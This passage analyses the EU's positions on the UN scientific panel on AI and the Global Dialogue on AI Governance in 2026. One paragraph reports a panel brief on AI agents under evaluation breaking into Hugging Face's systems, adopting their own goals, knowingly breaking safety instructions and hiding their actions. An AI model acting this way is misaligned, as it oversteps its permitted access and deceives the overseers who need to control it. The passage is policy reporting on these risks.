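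The resolution also leaves out rules of procedure. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. In the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, all member governments decide together how to handle conflicts of interest and approve reports. The UN Panel has had to work out many of these procedures itself, which protects it from government influence but leaves its members to police themselves.

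### The appointment vote of February 2026

More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated. Several UN bodies reviewed the candidates. The General Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list by 117 votes to 2 on 12 February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States, which had requested the vote, and Paraguay voted against the list, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. No EU country opposed the list or abstained, but 72 UN members did not vote, so the totals do not prove that all 27 EU countries voted in favour.

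The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, objected that the UN was going far beyond its "mandate and competence", according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. Euronews (2026) reported that she also urged the UN to focus on its core work, such as peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

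The Panel cannot regulate anything, so the objection is weak if it concerns formal powers but stronger if it concerns influence. Governments that want to restrict AI will find it easier to do so if they can cite a scientific body with the UN's authority, and American companies would bear much of the cost of those restrictions. The EU accepts that the Panel will have this influence and wants governments to start from shared evidence. The two sides disagree about whether the UN should supply it.

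Ukraine supported the Panel but was concerned that an expert Russia had nominated might have a conflict of interest, an early example of the problem with government nominations. The Group of 77 (2026) welcomed the list and said it had always wanted a transparent, merit-based selection with regional diversity. The EU and others stressed scientific excellence, independence and integrity.

Ten of the 40 members come from EU countries. Newswav's *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* names them:

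- Joelle Barral (France)
- Mark Coeckelbergh (Belgium)
- Anna Korhonen (Finland)
- Aleksandra Korolova (Latvia)
- Maximilian Nickel and Bernhard Schölkopf (Germany)
- Roman Orús (Spain)
- Johanna Pirker (Austria)
- Piotr Sankowski (Poland)
- Silvio Savarese (Italy)

EU countries make up 14% of the UN's membership but have a quarter of the Panel's seats. The limit of two members per nationality applies to each EU country separately, while the United States and China can have only two members each. The ten members from EU countries do not speak for the EU, but governments still take an interest in Panel members of their own nationality. Poland told the Assembly in June that it was proud to have a Polish citizen on the Panel, and Brazil made a similar remark about a Brazilian member.

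### The EU's questions and the co-chairs' answers

The Panel elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as its co-chairs. They first briefed the Assembly on 19 June 2026. The EU asked how the Panel handled conflicts of interest, given that many members had ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. According to the EEAS, the EU also wanted safeguards to keep those organisations out of the Panel's internal discussions.

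Oweke counted four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. The two members from the United States are both academics, so these four must be listed under other nationalities. The nationality rule therefore does little to limit American companies' presence, and the affiliation rule only limits each company to two employees on the Panel.

Ressa replied that members update their disclosures continually and that the Panel has confidentiality arrangements and strictly limits access to its meetings and documents. An automatic transcript, the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), records her as saying that members raise any concerns about undue influence with one another. These precautions are sensible, but outsiders cannot easily check them. She did not say in that answer whether the disclosures were public or when a member would have to withdraw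 from a discussion.

The EU also asked how the Panel dealt with scientific disagreements. Bengio said that each member could review the finished report and either sign it or have their disagreement recorded at the end. No one could veto what most members accepted. Nobody had recorded a dissent to the first report, which might mean that the evidence was clear, or that members had left out points they disagreed on. Ressa suggested that some disputed points had been left out. She described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", and said that consensus pushes a text towards the centre.

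Governments disagreed about how far the Panel should go. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, asked whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations", including for developing countries. India, which belongs to the G77, warned the Panel against prescribing policy and against focusing only on risks. The EU asked how the Panel would tell governments that a finding called for action without exceeding its mandate. Bengio answered that the Panel makes no recommendations because they would quickly politicise it, which is what the EU and the Nordic countries had wanted in 2025.

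The EU suggested that the Panel write thematic briefs on nine subjects, including the environment, children, the labour market, cybersecurity and AI's contribution to development. The resolution allows governments to give their views, and the Panel can ignore them. But the Panel depends on governments' donations, so if many of them submit such lists, it may find some hard to refuse. At the same meeting, Bengio asked for money for more gatherings like the one in Madrid in April, which he considered vital to finishing the report. Spain had offered to host the Panel's first in-person meeting.

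### The preliminary report and its critics

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the Assembly appointed its members. It plans a full annual report for 2027. The central warning, according to the report's web page, is that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. The Panel also describes a dilemma for governments, because they need evidence to make good rules, but conclusive evidence may arrive only after the chance to prevent harm has passed.

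The report covers seven areas, including the science of AI, its economic effects, security, human rights and child safety. One finding Ressa previewed in June was that AI leaves most of the world's languages behind. The co-chairs used stronger language when they presented the report. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio's warning that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Ressa said the forces driving AI forward would not deliver its benefits. Such statements come close to advocacy, and critics may not distinguish them from the Panel's agreed findings.

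The report relies partly on the International AI Safety Report, a separate review of advanced AI's capabilities and risks that Bengio also chaired. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* shows that the review's early advisers included government officials. Because the Panel's report draws on that review, agreement between them is not fully independent confirmation. Reusing the earlier work was still reasonable, because the Panel's task is to summarise existing research and it had little time.

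The writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticised the Panel's definition of AI by comparing it with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives". The EU's AI Act does not specify who sets the objectives, but describes systems as "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The Panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and mentions neither objectives nor design. Salvaggio argues that this wording makes AI seem to act by itself and hides the people who build it. He sees in it the influence of Bengio's concern about AI escaping human control.

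The Panel's own report, which Salvaggio quotes, partly answers this criticism by finding that decisions about design and deployment are the main causes of harm. A definition of AI also does not determine who is responsible for it. The AI Act sets out the duties of developers and users in separate provisions, which would still apply if its definition were closer to the Panel's. The Panel's wording has no official status, because governments removed work on common definitions from its tasks in 2024. But Salvaggio is right that governments may copy the wording into national laws. A body the EU supported could then spread a definition different from the EU's own.

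The EU did not respond to this criticism in the published part of its statement at the first Dialogue, a few days after the report came out. It said that discussions of AI needed "a credible, independent scientific baseline", which describes what it wants from the Panel but does not assess the report.

In September the Panel showed that it could respond to events by devoting its first thematic brief to an incident from that summer. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel's summary of the brief, reports that basic security practices failed and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but warned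 that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents.

The brief is the best evidence so far of the Panel's independence from industry, because it criticised methods that leading AI companies use and examined an incident at one of them. It also did not follow the EU's list closely, though the list included cybersecurity. The speed had drawbacks, since the Panel released an advance, unedited version, and Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

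## The Global Dialogue: what the EU wants it to produce

The Panel presents its report each year at the Dialogue, where governments and others can discuss what to do about the findings. EU governments wanted such a forum, but between September 2025 and July 2026 what they asked it to produce ranged from an exchange of experience to binding principles and a way to track whether governments keep them.

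### Rules for the first two meetings

The UN General Assembly tied the Dialogue to development in the 2025 resolution. Participants are to discuss AI governance so that AI helps to close digital divides and meet the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. The resolution contains seven topics:

1. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
2. Gaps in capacity, including computing power and skills in developing countries
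3. The social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
4. Interoperability, or how well different countries' approaches to governance work together
5. Human rights
6. Transparency, accountability and human oversight
7. Open-source software, open data and open AI models

Each Dialogue lasts up to two days and takes place alongside an existing UN conference, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. Governments do not negotiate the summary, so none of them can block its wording, and it does not commit them to anything.

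The co-chairs of the second Dialogue will also hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. They must take account of earlier summaries and of contributions from other groups, but only governments will decide on the understandings. The result will go to the review of the Compact during the Assembly's 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. The Assembly may then also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

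### From shared experience to binding principles

The EU's first requests, made at the launch in September 2025, were modest. Speaking for the EU, Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, asked for a multistakeholder space that would make progress "year after year" without duplicating other UN work. She also offered to share the EU's experience with the AI Act, according to *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue* (Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025).

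By 8 April 2026 the co-chairs had circulated a draft programme, and the EU complained that plenary discussions would take up more than one of the two days. It wanted interactive sessions, some of them organised by companies, researchers and civil society. New York University's Center on International Cooperation had already advised against two days of "scripted national statements" in its *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026). The EU also asked for a specific discussion of child safety. According to the EEAS, the EU ended its statement by calling for a follow-up mechanism to track whether governments carried out agreed principles, with "measurable accountability at national level". The EU repeated that request at a meeting in Geneva, according to its *Consultation on the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

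The EU promised a written contribution by the end of April, but no public copy has been found. The fullest account of what it wants is therefore the European Union's *EU Statement -- Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), which Daphné Barbotte of the EU delegation delivered in New York on 14 May. She asked for a baseline of "shared binding principles and guardrails, notably international human rights law". She also argued that companies' own assessments were not enough to justify trust in AI, and that outsiders must be able to check the systems. She said that common methods for auditing and certifying high-risk systems would be a valuable result of the Dialogue. The EU also wanted attention to agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) because existing rules do not adequately cover it.

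Barbotte objected to the co-chairs' plan to discuss human rights together with transparency, accountability and human oversight. She said that governments have binding duties on human rights, while the other three are mainly procedures that help to enforce those duties. The 2025 resolution supports her point, since it lists human rights as a separate topic. But in April the EU had itself suggested a session title that combined them, so it seems to have refined its view in the following weeks.

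Some of the EU's May requests came closer to the concerns of developing countries. It wanted the Dialogue to discuss who controls data and computing power, and how poorer countries could build "sovereign capacity" in AI. It also favoured frameworks for sharing data, although in 2024 it had refused to support an intergovernmental one. It did not offer new money or say that governments should negotiate the data frameworks at the UN.

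In Geneva in July, Roberto Viola, the European Commission's director-general for digital policy, spoke for the EU in much more general terms. The text of his speech that the EU published still gives child safety a prominent place, but does not mention binding principles, audits, agentic AI or a follow-up mechanism. Viola said that success would depend on greater clarity about AI's opportunities and challenges, and on participants' willingness to keep working together. He was giving a short speech to a large meeting, so he may have left the other requests for later.

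### Can the EU have binding principles without a central body?

In 2024 the EU opposed centralised UN structures, and in April 2026 it was still warning against adding to the many existing AI forums. A UN body that checked whether 193 governments were following binding rules would be far more centralised than anything the EU rejected in the Compact. But in May the EU suggested a roadmap for putting the Dialogue at the centre of global AI governance.

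These positions are compatible if the EU does not want new law. The only binding principles it named were those of international human rights law, which governments have already accepted in treaties. The Dialogue could confirm that these principles apply to AI and leave each government to implement them. Standards organisations could develop the audit methods. Governments could report progress through existing procedures, such as the Human Rights Council's regular review of every UN member. The EU did not mention that review, but using it would avoid creating a new institution.

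Even then, the principles would bind some governments more than others. The United States has not ratified the UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, and China has not ratified the one on civil and political rights. The EU has also not said who should collect and judge the reports, or who should pay for this work.

A more basic problem is that the Dialogue has no agreed principles to track yet. The 2027 consultations are the first chance to agree on some, and only governments will negotiate there. In 2025 the Nordic countries, three of them EU members, asked for no negotiated outcomes. If the EU wants the Dialogue's results to carry more weight, it has to rely more on the intergovernmental bargaining it usually tries to limit.

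The request for tracking also strengthens the American case against UN involvement, because measuring what governments do at home would make Washington's warning about centralised control more plausible, even if the mechanism relied on existing law.

### The first Dialogue, July 2026

Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, an EU member state, co-chaired the meeting on 6 and 7 July. Tammsaar worked for the whole Assembly, but his priorities resembled the EU's. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Media stakeout* (2026), he told reporters that human rights were the foundation for all of it and "not a brake for innovation".

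Attendance figures differ between sources. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives a total of over 3,000 people, including more than 60 ministers, from 163 national delegations and more than 1,000 organisations. The European Union's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) gives over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives 2,200 from over 100 countries. Some of these figures may count registrations and others the people who came.

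The EU probably gained little on plenary time. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists about six hours of plenary debate, or eight with the opening and the Panel's presentation. The thematic discussions had five hours, with two sessions running at once. The sessions on safe AI and on human rights took place at the same time, although the EU had called the two subjects "very interlinked".

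Many non-governmental groups attended, but their attendance does not establish how much influence they had. The Global Network Initiative reported that, at an event straight after the Dialogue, participants from civil society, companies and universities asked for more openness about how the co-chairs shaped the agenda and used written submissions. They also wanted communities affected by AI to have more than a symbolic role.

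The consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Submissions were voluntary, so the ranking does not measure world opinion. But it suggests that the EU has a practical reason to want non-governmental groups to take part, since they tend to share its concern with safeguards.

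The governments' priority is understandable, because most countries other than the United States and China cannot yet develop advanced AI. Tanner and colleagues note the Panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The statement from the G77 and China does not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!. They suggest that universal access to AI is a more promising basis for agreement. The omission does not prove that developing countries reject the EU's approach, since Uruguay, a G77 member, called in its own statement for human-centric AI based on human rights law.

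The United States took part at working level. Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science and technology office, emphasised AI adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty. Washington disputes the forum's authority, but an American who thinks AI's benefits depend on rapid adoption still has some reason to attend, because other governments might otherwise agree on more restrictive language without hearing that argument.

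The meeting also produced some evidence for the EU's complaint about duplication. UN agencies had mapped their own work on AI capacity-building and found 623 initiatives across 66 UN bodies, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Only 87 involved more than one body, though separate projects do not necessarily duplicate each other. The EU had asked for this kind of overview in May, when the agencies were already working on it because of an earlier General Assembly decision.

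The AI fund that the EU had opposed in 2024 came up again. A Swiss journalist told the President of the General Assembly that Guterres had just announced recommendations on such a fund. Viola did not mention the fund in his speech.

### The co-chairs' summary

López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of "emerging convergence" they saw: AI's promise and wider effects; the need for investment to close the gaps between countries; human rights, especially the protection of children; and cooperation among governments and other groups.

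The table compares the EU's main requests with the meeting and these four areas.

| What the EU asked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Less plenary time | Plenary debate still took longer than the thematic discussions |
| Participation by non-governmental groups | More than 1,000 organisations attended, and the co-chairs called for stronger multistakeholder engagement |
| Child safety | The co-chairs singled out the protection of children |
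| Human rights apart from procedural safeguards | One session covered both, but the area of convergence on human rights does not mention the safeguards |
| Shared binding principles | No binding principles; human rights "must be considered" throughout the AI life cycle |
| Independent auditing | Not among the areas of convergence |
| Attention to agentic AI | Not among the areas of convergence |
| A mechanism to track commitments | Not among the areas of convergence |
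| Better links between existing initiatives | The co-chairs called for "greater coherence and complementarity" |
| A summary that records disagreement | The co-chairs wrote that views still differed on the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance |

The EU did best where its requests were general or already popular. Child safety is the clearest match, but leaders of the Group of Seven had called for better protection of minors in June, and Guterres proposed a child safety pledge in Geneva. The EU's more demanding ideas, on audits and tracking, would have placed new expectations on companies and governments. The co-chairs did not present them as areas of growing agreement.

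### The AI Act delay and the smaller groups

The EU offers to share its experience, but when governments negotiate their common understandings, it will be promoting rules that companies have not yet had to follow. In the summer of 2026, it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including the documentation and human oversight that it recommends to others. The first of these duties were due to start in August 2026 but will now apply from December 2027, after both the second Dialogue and the planned start of the Compact review.

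The EU also does much of its AI diplomacy outside the UN. In June the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. That month the Group of Seven, in which the EU takes part, invited the heads of leading AI companies to lunch with its leaders. A government outside these groups could reasonably suspect that a few countries settle questions of chips and investment among themselves and leave statements of principle to the UN.

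In Geneva, Viola defended the AI Act as a law that intervenes only where risks are too high, and argued that people will not adopt technology they do not trust, but he did not address the delay. The Commission had justified the delay by saying that companies needed technical standards that were not ready. The EU has not abandoned the duties, and the AI Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August. Its difficulty in preparing standards on time could be useful experience for other governments if it discusses the problem openly. Viola's remark that "we do not know everything" leaves room for that, but it does not give others a reason to accept binding principles while the EU gives its own companies more time.

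The EU has a better answer on the smaller groups. In May it said that the Dialogue should connect existing forums and identify real gaps, which assumes that those forums continue. Pax Silica's work on supply chains hardly overlaps with the Dialogue's. Its membership is also not limited to rich countries, since El Salvador, Costa Rica and Panama joined at the same time as the EU. But the Dialogue can connect these groups only if their members report to it what they have agreed, and the EU has not promised to report.

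### New York, May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. Estonia's role has ended, so no EU member state will help run the first negotiation on common understandings.

The timetable is tight. The Center on International Cooperation explains in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) that the Compact review is due in September 2027, not alongside the May meeting as Tanner and colleagues write. In May 2026 the EU proposed informal groups and regular consultations to continue the work between the two Dialogues. These would give other groups a way to influence the text before governments negotiate it. It is unclear whether the EU has responded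 jointly to the summary since September, or told the new co-chairs which of its earlier requests it still considers essential.

Tanner and colleagues report that experts who met at the Brookings Institution in July said the Dialogue's mandate covers only one more meeting. But the resolution provides for a meeting every year and has no end date, although it fixes the time and place only for 2026 and 2027.
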